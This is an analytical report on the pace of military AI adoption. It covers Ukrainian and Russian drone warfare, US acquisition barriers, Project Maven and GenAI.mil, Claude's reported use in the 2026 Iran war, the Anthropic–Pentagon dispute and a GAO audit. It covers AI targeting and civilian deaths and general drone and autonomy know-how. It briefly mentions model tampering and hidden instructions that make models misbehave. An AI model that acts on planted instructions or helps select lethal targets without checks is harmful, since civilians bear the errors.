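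The dates are approximate because neither army announces when it starts using a new system. FPV drones took a little over a year to go from first use to wide use, and effective jamming followed within months. Pilots then switched to radio frequencies that the jammers did not cover, and jammer makers adapted to cover those too. A radio or jammer could become useless within weeks.

Russia found a more lasting solution to jamming, the fibre-optic drone. It unrolls a hair-thin glass cable behind it, often 10 kilometres long or more, and signals travel through the cable instead of over a radio link that can be jammed. The reel is heavy, and the cable can catch on trees. In early 2025, about a year after the first fibre-optic drones appeared, Russian crews used them to attack the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. That September, Russia was making over 50,000 a month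 of one model, the Prince Vandal, according to *More Than 50,000 KVN Drones Are Made in Russia Every Month* (Sukhorukov, 2025). Ukraine had known about the idea since the first wrecks were found, but its units got large numbers of these drones months after Russian units did.

Interceptors are small, fast drones that hunt other drones. Ukrainian crews first used them against reconnaissance drones, and by summer 2025 against Shaheds. A charity quoted in Powers's article says they cost under $2,000 each, while an air-defence missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The standard Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor flying at 300 catches one 5 kilometres ahead in less than three minutes.

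Interceptors can't catch a drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour from behind in this way, and Russia has been building drones that fast. In June 2026 Syrskyi said that Russia planned to raise the share of jet-powered drones in its attacks to half (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*). Daily News' *Production of Jet "Shaheds" in Russia Has Exceeded That of the Ordinary Geran-2* (2026) reports that Russia launched 180 of them in 2025 and 1,400 between the start of June and mid-August 2026. That is a rise from about 15 a month to more than 500. The same report puts production at about 3,000 a month, while UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* puts it at 2,000. On either figure, Russia was mass-producing a counter about a year after interceptors started to work.

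The cycle complicates the idea of a diffusion lag, because technology in this war seldom stays effective for long and armies have to keep adopting new versions. If an army took three years to perfect and field a jammer, the drones it was designed to stop would no longer be in use.

### Who made speed possible?

Ukraine's drone effort began outside the defence ministry, with volunteers who had flown home-made reconnaissance drones in the east since 2014. A defence minister later disbanded their best-known unit, Aerorozvidka, and the army revived it only in October 2021, as Russian troops gathered on the border. Seven years of limited war had not made the drones a priority. After February 2022, charities and soldiers' friends bought thousands of Chinese camera drones, and hobbyists who had raced FPV drones began to arm them. The push came from volunteers, charities and hobbyists rather than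 from the civilian leaders whom Barry Posen credits with military change.

Ukraine's government helped mostly by removing obstacles. In July 2022 it began raising money through its Army of Drones campaign. In 2023 it lifted import duties on drones and their parts and let manufacturers earn up to 25% profit on state orders. From 2025 brigades received a monthly budget to buy drones themselves, so a unit facing a new jammer could order a different radio without waiting for the central government.

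Brave1, a Ukrainian government agency founded in April 2023, gives grants to weapons start-ups and connects them with army units that will try their products. A company can get feedback from a drone crew in the morning and change its software that evening. In July 2025 Brave1 opened this system to foreign companies under the name "Test in Ukraine". They send a product and train Ukrainian users, often online, then get a report on how it performed.

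Units also compete for equipment. A crew that uploads video of a confirmed hit earns points it can exchange for drones in Brave1's online shop. Under the 2025 rates, destroying a tank earned 40 points, and a heavy bomber drone cost 43. In January 2026 Zelensky presented an expanded version called E-Points, according to his office's *Ukraine Must Maintain Leadership and Prevail in Every Cycle of Technological Development* (2026). The scheme gives officials quick evidence of which drones work, which guides funding. It also favors work that looks good on video over scouting and jamming, which rarely do.

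Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, in June 2024. That gave drone officers their own career path and someone senior to argue for them. By then, first-person-view (FPV) drones had been in wide use for at least six months.

### What remained slow?

Units needed skilled crews as well as drones. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. A good crew needs a pilot, someone to prepare the explosives and often a second drone to find targets, and becoming expert takes months of practice at the front. The points system probably widened the gap between units, since the best crews earned the most new drones.

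A lack of money held Ukraine back for at least two years. In September 2024, Denisova reported a deputy minister's statement that factories could make more than 3 million drones a year but needed foreign financing. By October 2026, money was no longer the only problem, since €15.4 billion of the European defence support available for the year was still unused, according to Powers.

Parts were another constraint. Ukraine's security council says the country now makes drone components itself, but in 2025 both armies still depended heavily on China for motors, batteries, cameras and the fibre in the cables. Ukraine also had more than 160 companies making FPV drones, which helped with experimentation but made repairs harder because a spare part for one drone often did not fit another.

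Ukraine was slow to reform central procurement. In January 2025 a public quarrel between the defence minister and the head of the procurement agency disrupted the agency's leadership. An official online marketplace where brigades could order drones directly from manufacturers opened only that summer, more than three years into the invasion.

Russia started more slowly than Ukraine, then scaled up faster in some areas. Janes traces its growth to an order from Putin in December 2022, followed by 28 instructions covering factories, parts and training. By July 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, claimed that Russia was producing nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day. A Ukrainian observer called this false in Espreso's *Military expert refutes Russia's claim of 4,000 daily FPV drone production*. Belousov's figure matches Putin's total for the year, but both came from the same government, so the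 match is weak evidence for either.

Russia's central direction suited mass production of a few proven models. In 2024 Russia founded Rubicon, a drone centre that tested tactics, hunted Ukrainian drone crews and trained other units. It also copied some of Ukraine's decentralised methods. One Russian army group assembles over 1,000 drones a month just behind the front, according to RT's *Dnepr Group Assembles More Than 1,000 Drones a Month* (2026).

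Russia achieved some of its speed by exploiting young people. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025) reports that the drone factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, uses the labour of children and teenagers. The organisers of a patriotic youth game for ages 7 to 21 claimed that more than 240,000 students had completed its drone course.

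### How autonomous are the drones?

Most of these drones are remote-controlled weapons, so even several million of them are little evidence of AI use. Autonomy means the drone carries out a function, such as steering to a target, without a person controlling it at that moment. Autonomy has spread much less evenly than the drones.

Long-range drones have flown by themselves from the start, following a programmed route to fixed coordinates. Newer ones can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images when satellite navigation fails. Both methods are in regular use, but a person picks the target hours in advance.

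The most useful autonomous function for FPV drones is terminal guidance. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen, then software tracks its shape in the video and steers the rest of the way. The drone keeps steering towards the target even if it loses its link to the pilot. Several Ukrainian companies had sold such systems to front-line units by 2024. In July 2025, Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under an American contract. Even if Ukraine used only 3 million FPVs that year, those kits would have equipped about 1% of them.

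Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If a $500 drone hits one time in five, each hit costs $2,500. Adding a $100 guidance kit that raises the rate to three in four would cut that to $800. Every unit should want the kit at that price, but most drones flew without one in 2025, which suggests that the advantage was smaller in ordinary use or that reliable kits were scarce. The high figures describe systems working as intended, and no published trial has compared similar crews with and without the kits. The software could also lose a target that drove behind a tree or lock onto the wrong shape in poor light.

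Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, combined human control and autonomy. Pilots steered the drones remotely through Russia's mobile network. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost the signal and completed a planned route by themselves. The service had chosen in advance which aircraft to hit.

Drones that look for their own targets are less established. In 2023 a Ukrainian company, Saker, said its drones had attacked vehicles without a human decision, but nobody outside the company confirmed how often or how well they had done so. Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, had reached combat on a small scale by 2025. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Soldiers chose the target, and the drones worked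 out when each should strike.

Two announcements from 2026 suggest that drone autonomy was still being developed. Powers mentions that Britain signed an agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to build AI drone swarms. Kommersant's *Manturov Urges Savings on Interceptor Drones* (2026) reports that in July Manturov called for interceptors with cheaper, standardised parts and more autonomy. Kommersant's *Defence Ministry Board Discusses Neural Networks and Growth in Drone Deliveries* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry confirmed the same day that it was using language models, though that may mean little more than office work.

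In the well-documented uses, a person almost always chooses the target and the software takes over afterwards. Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to automate that choice, because a drone that doesn't need a link to its operator can keep working when the link is jammed. Both have been trying to do this for three years of war, and they seem to be held back more by technical limits than by reluctance. Small, cheap computers have trouble telling a Russian armoured vehicle from a Ukrainian one of the same Soviet design.

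### What did the threat change?

The war greatly shortened the delay in military adoption of FPV drones. Hobbyists had raced them since the early 2010s, but for about a decade hardly any army was interested. Once Ukraine was fighting for survival, wide use took little more than a year, compared with three or four years for the major production efforts of the Second World War. NATO armies could have bought the same parts and mostly did not, which is good evidence that the threat to Ukraine mattered.

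Shortage also mattered. Ukraine's security council traces the FPV drone's arrival on the battlefield to the lack of artillery shells in 2023. Artillery crews without shells needed a substitute, even an imperfect one. The drone was also unusually easy to adopt because it was cheap and its parts were commercially available. Russia's record suggests that rapid adoption doesn't require a threat to national survival. Russia faced no such threat, but its army caught up within about two years because Ukraine was using the drones against it every day.

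The haste removed a safeguard. Sullivan, a law professor at the American military academy, quotes the head of Brave1 as telling foreign companies that "there's no need to wait months for testing permits". In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026), he argues that when a product fails, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the harm while the company collects the data, but he documents no particular accident.

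Most failures of small drones do less harm than the B-29's did, because nobody is on board. A drone that crashes costs a few hundred dollars, but its crew may have revealed their position by flying it, and the infantry relying on it are left without help. Ukrainian soldiers had a strong reason to accept these risks, since their alternative was often to fight without the weapon, but civilians near the front were put at risk without being given a choice. The number of people hurt by failed tests is unknown, because neither army publishes a count and it is hard to tell in a war zone whether a drone hit the wrong target because of the pilot, jamming or the software.

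## What slows the United States military's adoption of AI?

Unlike Ukraine's drone makers, an American company selling to the US military usually has to go through a long acquisition process, in which the Pentagon defines, funds, tests and buys equipment and software. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and far more money than Ukraine, but its forces have often taken years to turn a good prototype into something most units can use.

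### From prototype to programme

Suppose a small company has AI software that predicts when an army truck's engine will fail. A brigade tries it in the spring of 2026, likes it, and wants every brigade to have it.

The army first needs a requirement, which is an approved statement of what it lacks and what would fill the gap. Until August 2025, large programmes also had to pass a joint review by all the services. One widely quoted estimate was that this review took more than 800 days.

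Then the army needs money. In mid-2026 its planners are working on the budget for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027. If the brigade's report reaches them too late, the software has to wait until October 2028. Congress also rarely finishes the budget on time. It usually passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution, which keeps spending at the previous year's level and generally forbids new programmes. If the trial funding runs out in spring 2027 and long-term funding arrives in early 2028, the company has to pay its engineers for most of a year without a customer, a gap that people in the industry call the valley of death.

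The software also needs a security approval, called an authority to operate, before it can run on a military network. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that getting approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in the army, navy and air force. In the army, approval for the office network does not cover computers in the field, which need a separate assessment.

Testers must check the software on data the company didn't train it on, because a model can perform much better on examples it has already seen. Each service also sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough. In Courtney's example, the air force has certified an AI that monitors aircraft engines, and the navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The navy's testers would start again and would not have to read the air force's results.

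Finally, the company needs maintenance records, but different units may label the same fault differently. Somebody has to reconcile the labels before the software can learn from all the records.

Weapons take much longer to deliver than software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in June 2025 that major weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. The GAO also found in 2023 that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI.

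### Maven's nine years

Project Maven shows that an AI product can spread without completing this process. The Defense Department started it in April 2017, and forces in the Middle East were using its first algorithms on drone video by the end of that year. Its best-known product is now the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system puts many sources of intelligence on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons to strike them.

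Project Maven's administration moved more slowly. In 2022 the Defense Department began dividing the project between an intelligence agency and the department's own Chief Digital and AI Office. That October, a senior official blamed a continuing resolution for delaying the transfer of the office's share, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*.

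The ceiling on the Maven Smart System contract rose from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the system a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the budget and a place in the department's five-year plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

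Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that Maven grew so quickly because it had so little structure, and that it would have grown more slowly had it become a programme of record earlier. But Probasco also attributed its lack of formal training and shortage of computing power to the fact that it lacked that status, since the services start work on these in earnest only once a product is a programme of record. Avoiding the process therefore sped up access to Maven but delayed training and computing power for it.

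War seems to have increased demand for Maven. About 50,000 people used the system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). James Mazol, a senior research official, linked the growth to the American campaign against Iran that year. The war was not the only cause, because the department was also opening the system to more commands. In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give accounts to authorised staff, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

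The number of accounts does not show how well people use them. Better evidence comes from Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, who said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Stanley also told Harper's audience that the military used AI well for tactical tasks but had not yet connected its supply and purchasing data for a long war.

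### The Defense Innovation Unit and Replicator

The department founded the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 to buy commercial technology quickly. The unit aims to sign prototype contracts within 60 to 90 days, using agreements that are exempt from many purchasing rules. A successful prototype can go into production without a new competition, and the GAO reported in 2025 that about half of the unit's completed prototypes had done so. That is a good rate for experimental products, but a production contract can be small. The GAO also found that the unit lacked the measures to assess how well its work was meeting the military's needs.

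Replicator was a larger test. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in numbers. The department planned to spend about $1 billion over two years, taking some of it from existing accounts to avoid waiting for a new budget. Troops received the first drones in May 2024, only nine months after the announcement.

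By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands, according to press reports. Some were unreliable, and others were too expensive or slow to make. Software to coordinate drones from different companies was also hard to build. Replicator had shortened the wait for money and approval, which left manufacturing and engineering as the main causes of delay.

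A newer effort, the Drone Dominance Program, planned in September 2026 to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of its second competition, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). If Ukraine makes 8 to 10 million drones a year, it makes 60,000 in less than three days.

### The reforms of 2025

In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to use a faster purchasing route for software by default. In April President Donald Trump ordered the defence department to prefer commercial products and flexible contracts. In August Hegseth abolished the joint review of requirements, an 800-day step for the programmes that had needed it.

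In November Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the officials who ran groups of programmes with "portfolio acquisition executives", who have more freedom to move effort between related projects. Congress required the same change in the defence act it passed in December, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

In May 2025, Hegseth also cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half, saying this would save money and remove duplication. Unlike the other reforms, which changed how officials choose and buy products, this one left fewer people to check them.

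The budget calendar delays the reforms too. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered each portfolio executive to set aside money for rapid upgrades, but only starting in fiscal 2028, which begins 21 months after the order.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent military leaders an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026). The government now uses that name for the Defense Department, though Congress has not made it official. Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and wrote that "speed wins". He told officials to treat adoption rates and the time between updates as decisive.

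Seven "pace-setting projects" were meant to show how this would work:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-based simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
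| Project Grant | Using AI to vary the pressure on adversaries and interpret how they respond |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | A standard way to build and deploy AI agents for office work |

Each project had one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and six months to give a first demonstration with its intended users. Every service, regional command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that would follow.

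Hegseth also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to give users the newest models within 30 days of public release. A supplier's ability to do this would be a main criterion in future purchases. Offices that refused the AI office's requests for data had seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly. It could waive requirements not set by law, including the department's own rules on security approval, testing, contracts and hiring, and it could refer other obstacles to senior officials. Hegseth told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

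In the most disputed sentence of his memo, Hegseth told staff that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment. He may have meant whether AI systems act as intended or, since the passage is about organisational speed, whether offices agree with one another. Either way, he was telling staff to go ahead before they had settled every problem. If he meant AI behaviour, he was also telling them to accept some risk of the systems misbehaving, and citing the AI race as the reason.

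### Which deadlines did the department meet?

The six-month deadline for first demonstrations passed in July. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed it and said nothing about the projects' status. Work had begun on at least some of them. Officials chose 25 companies for a Swarm Forge event in early June (Jamison, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, 2026) and unveiled Agent Network later that month (Edwards, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, 2026). But both steps come before demonstrating that a system works for the people who will use it.

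GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and gained over 800,000 users within about a month, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In a January speech, Hegseth said xAI's Grok would join "later this month", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Grok arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT, according to Vincent's (2026) *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Grok was seven months late even though it had the defence secretary's personal backing and was joining an unclassified platform that was already running.

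The department can sometimes replace AI models faster than this. After it fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use, it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

The Barrier Removal Board is harder to judge, because no list of its waivers seems to be public. Kane and Chaudhry credit the department with removing many of its own rules over 18 months, and think this was overdue. But they argue that it has not built the staff, testing capacity and legal expertise to use AI widely. In May, for example, it raised the number of AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

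Funding has been uneven. An August memo directed $244 million to Palantir through 2027, according to Jamison's *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (2026). In September officials announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions of dollars, but had committed only $50 million, less than 1% of the total. The rest depended on Congress, according to Lawrence's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026). Congress had by then passed another continuing resolution, which lasts until 11 December and blocks new defence production, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). The same obstacle held up Maven in 2022.

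### What can an order remove?

Rivalry with China affects acquisition mainly by persuading leaders to give orders like Hegseth's. How much time they save depends on the barrier:

| Barrier | Can the defence secretary remove it by order? |
|---|---|
| Joint review of requirements | Yes, and Hegseth did |
| Repeated security approvals | Largely, by making each service accept the others' approvals |
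| Offices that refuse to share data | Largely |
| Data with incompatible labels | No, people have to convert it |
| Lack of skilled staff and testers | Only slowly, through hiring and training |
| Old or changing networks | No, they take money and engineering |
| Too little secure computing power | No, it takes money and construction |
| Money for new programmes | Mostly no, because Congress decides |
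| Duties set by law | No |

A lack of secure computing power is a barrier that willingness alone cannot remove. Mazol told Harper's audience that the department cannot train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre. It wants secure centres of its own, and in September it was still asking Congress to pay for them.

Legal limits are less rigid than they look. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. Such a command needs legislation, but Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the officials setting it up wrote in November that Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not act. The officials aim to have the command partly working by October 2027.

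Congress could also change the law or provide money quickly if its members felt threatened enough, as they did in the Second World War. The department would still be short of testers and usable data for some time.

### When a barrier is a safeguard

Some of these barriers exist to catch failures. A security review may find that an AI system lets an outsider read classified files. Realistic testing could have exposed the Mark 14 torpedo's faults before World War II. Congress's control over funding lets elected representatives ask what the military is buying and why.

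Congress added AI safeguards in the same December 2025 defence act. It gave the department 180 days to write an AI security policy that covers threats such as tampering with models and hidden instructions that make them misbehave. It also required a team to set common standards for testing models. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these duties, though the department could carry them out badly or late.

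Kane and Chaudhry argue that dropping checks can slow adoption as well as make it riskier, because soldiers learn to ignore a system that fails in ways nobody warned them about. Soldiers may also trust a system too much, since a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates looks reliable even when it is wrong. Kane and Chaudhry's error figures come from a test of models now well out of date, but better models do not remove the problem of too much trust, because people check a system less carefully when it is usually right.

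The rush to make Maven a programme of record raised a similar worry. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing and clear accountability. But in *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that such a hurried transition had probably left security flaws. Feinberg did allow officials to adjust the timetable if a task would disrupt Maven's delivery to its users.

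The strongest argument for reform is that much of the delay doesn't make anyone safer. Suppose a security approval takes 150 days, of which reviewers spend 20 examining the software and 130 waiting for forms, meetings and signatures. Removing the waiting would meet Hegseth's 30-day target with every check in place, while waiving the examination would still leave the department 100 days over it. The military could also avoid repeating tests. For example, the navy could accept the air force's results on how an engine-monitoring model was built and secured, then test only how it performs on a ship.

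## Has rivalry between the United States and China rushed AI into government and military use?

American officials often cite China when they defend the rapid adoption of AI. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It is harder to tell whether the rivalry has made either government adopt AI faster or use it less carefully.

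### The nuclear-power analogy

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will rush to adopt AI unsafely, and they explain why by comparing civilian AI to nuclear power. The great powers raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. People living near the stations bore most of the risk, and their opposition held the technology back in many countries.

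The history of nuclear power only partly supports this, because harm at home does not restrain a government unless the public can find out about it and punish those responsible. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 exposed weaknesses in the reactor design also used at Chernobyl, but the Soviet authorities did not tell the operators there. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and some Welsh farmers faced limits on selling their sheep until 2012.

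### Why military AI might be different

Sullivan, the law professor who criticised weapons testing in Ukraine, argued in March 2026 that these restraints are weak in armed forces. A hospital has reason to wait because it may face lawsuits if it buys a bad AI tool, but a small advantage can matter enormously in war, so commanders have reason to use a tool before they fully understand it. If it fails, taxpayers lose money, and soldiers or foreign civilians may die. Secrecy also hides many failures. A judge will notice if a chatbot invents a court case, but outsiders rarely see the intelligence behind an air strike.

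Some of Sullivan's evidence is weaker than the argument itself. Sullivan sees the Pentagon's four AI contracts of mid-2025, worth up to $200 million each, as a sign that the military can absorb losses no business would accept. But paying for several approaches is also a sensible response to uncertainty, as it was for the American atomic bomb project in 1942. Commanders are also not always eager to pursue a possible advantage. The British air force, for example, spent most of 1942 refusing to move bombers to the Atlantic.

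Sullivan's main example is Israel's war in Gaza, where the Israeli military used two AI systems: the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants. Sullivan writes that such tools raised the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The comparison comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who was describing the 2021 fighting.

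Sullivan argues that finding more targets can mean more civilian deaths even if every target is lawful. The law requires officers to weigh the expected civilian harm from each strike against its military value, but sets no limit on the total harm from all strikes. If officers accept one civilian death for each target of a certain value, they accept 50 deaths for 50 targets. If software finds 5,000 such targets, they can accept 5,000 deaths without breaking this rule.

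The accuracy of Lavender is disputed. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, and that some officers spent only about 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either account against the records, which supports Sullivan's point about secrecy. But Israel was fighting a war against Hamas, so the case is not evidence about rivalry between the United States and China.

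### How many people use GenAI.mil?

Officials have given these figures for the growth of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, which staff use mainly for office work:

| Date | Figure | What officials said it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch in December 2025 | 80,000 | People in the department using generative AI |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Different people who had used the portal |
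| June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" |
| July | Almost 1.7 million | Users of the portal |
| September | 1.7 million | People who had used the portal |
| September | About 500,000 | People using generative AI nearly every day |
| September | Over 2 million | Users in a single week |

The February figure comes from the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the July figure from Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The June figure conflicts with the July one, because two million people can't have used the portal in one week if only 1.7 million had ever used it. DefenseScoop (2026) attributes the June figure to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who was probably describing everyone who had used the portal.

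The most useful figure is James Mazol's estimate of half a million frequent users, which he gave at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. That is about one in six of the department's three million people, which is rapid growth for nine months. Part of the earlier delay was easy to remove. Michael said staff had not known where to find AI or what the rules allowed.

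There is less evidence that the portal has changed how the department works. The Department of War says that staff have cut the time many tasks take from months to days, but it gave no examples in its announcement. Staff had created 100,000 AI agents by April. In September Stanley was still considering how to fit agents into the department's work, and he worried about a shortage of computing power.

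The launch was hurried and poorly prepared. A pop-up saying "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and DefenseScoop quotes a senior army official whose office wondered whether an enemy had hacked them. But a confusing launch of office software does little harm compared with a mistake in choosing a target.

### Claude and the war against Iran

Maven, the military's system for finding and tracking targets, is better evidence that operations have changed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting team of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 had in the Iraq war.

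But reaching this speed took almost nine years, partly because staff had to connect data from many separate systems. The project's founding director said analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also traces AI targeting back nearly a decade, and describes the scale and pace of the attacks on Iran as new.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has been part of Maven for a much shorter time. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran war differ. The Decoder summarises press reports that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude mainly helps staff use Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets.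 Both accounts can be right if the press reports describe Maven as a whole. Grok also played some part in the strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026).

Early in the war, an American Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and American intelligence apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that AI now lets the military select targets faster than people can check them.

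That is plausible, since 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although staff can prepare many in advance. But a slower process could have relied on the same outdated record. According to military research cited by Sullivan, misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, long before Claude existed. To blame speed, investigators would need to show that staff had skipped a check or had less time for it than in earlier campaigns.

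Secrecy makes that difficult even for the company that made the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part Claude had played in the school strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). A company can't easily correct a fault in its product if it never learns how customers used it.

The war is also weak evidence about the effect of rivalry with China. American leaders had built up Maven partly with China in mind, but they used it at this scale because they were fighting Iran.

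### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that restricted its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When they renegotiated the contract in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to remove those limits and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. On 27 February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and less than a day later US forces reportedly used Claude as they began the attack on Iran.

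The Pentagon argues that it should decide how to use a product within the law. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. The law still applies, as do the Pentagon's own policies, including a 2023 directive that requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But Anthropic's contract gave the public a second protection that officials could not waive by themselves.

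The courts have not settled the matter. Vincent reported that in late August a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless". In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

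The Pentagon made its own adoption of AI harder by demanding fewer restrictions. It dropped a plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil because of the dispute. Claude had also powered Maven's language features until then, and Michael said the Pentagon could not easily switch on other models in its classified systems. It had signed contracts with four companies but depended on a single supplier for those systems.

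### The audit of October 2026

The GAO, Congress's auditor, checked how well the Pentagon follows its own principles for using AI responsibly. In 2022, the Pentagon turned those principles into 64 lines of work, such as developing tools and processes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that officials counted 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon in February 2026. The officials thought the true number was higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

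The GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, says the projects included target-recognition weapons. EconoTimes gives the results:

| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Did any of the project's requirements match the responsible-AI principles? | Four said none did |
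| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Would anyone continuously monitor the AI's output after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |

All ten had taken at least one step towards governing their project properly. The GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common the gaps are across the department.

Central oversight was also weak. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) also reported this shortage in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. A council meant to resolve problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were still unfinished.

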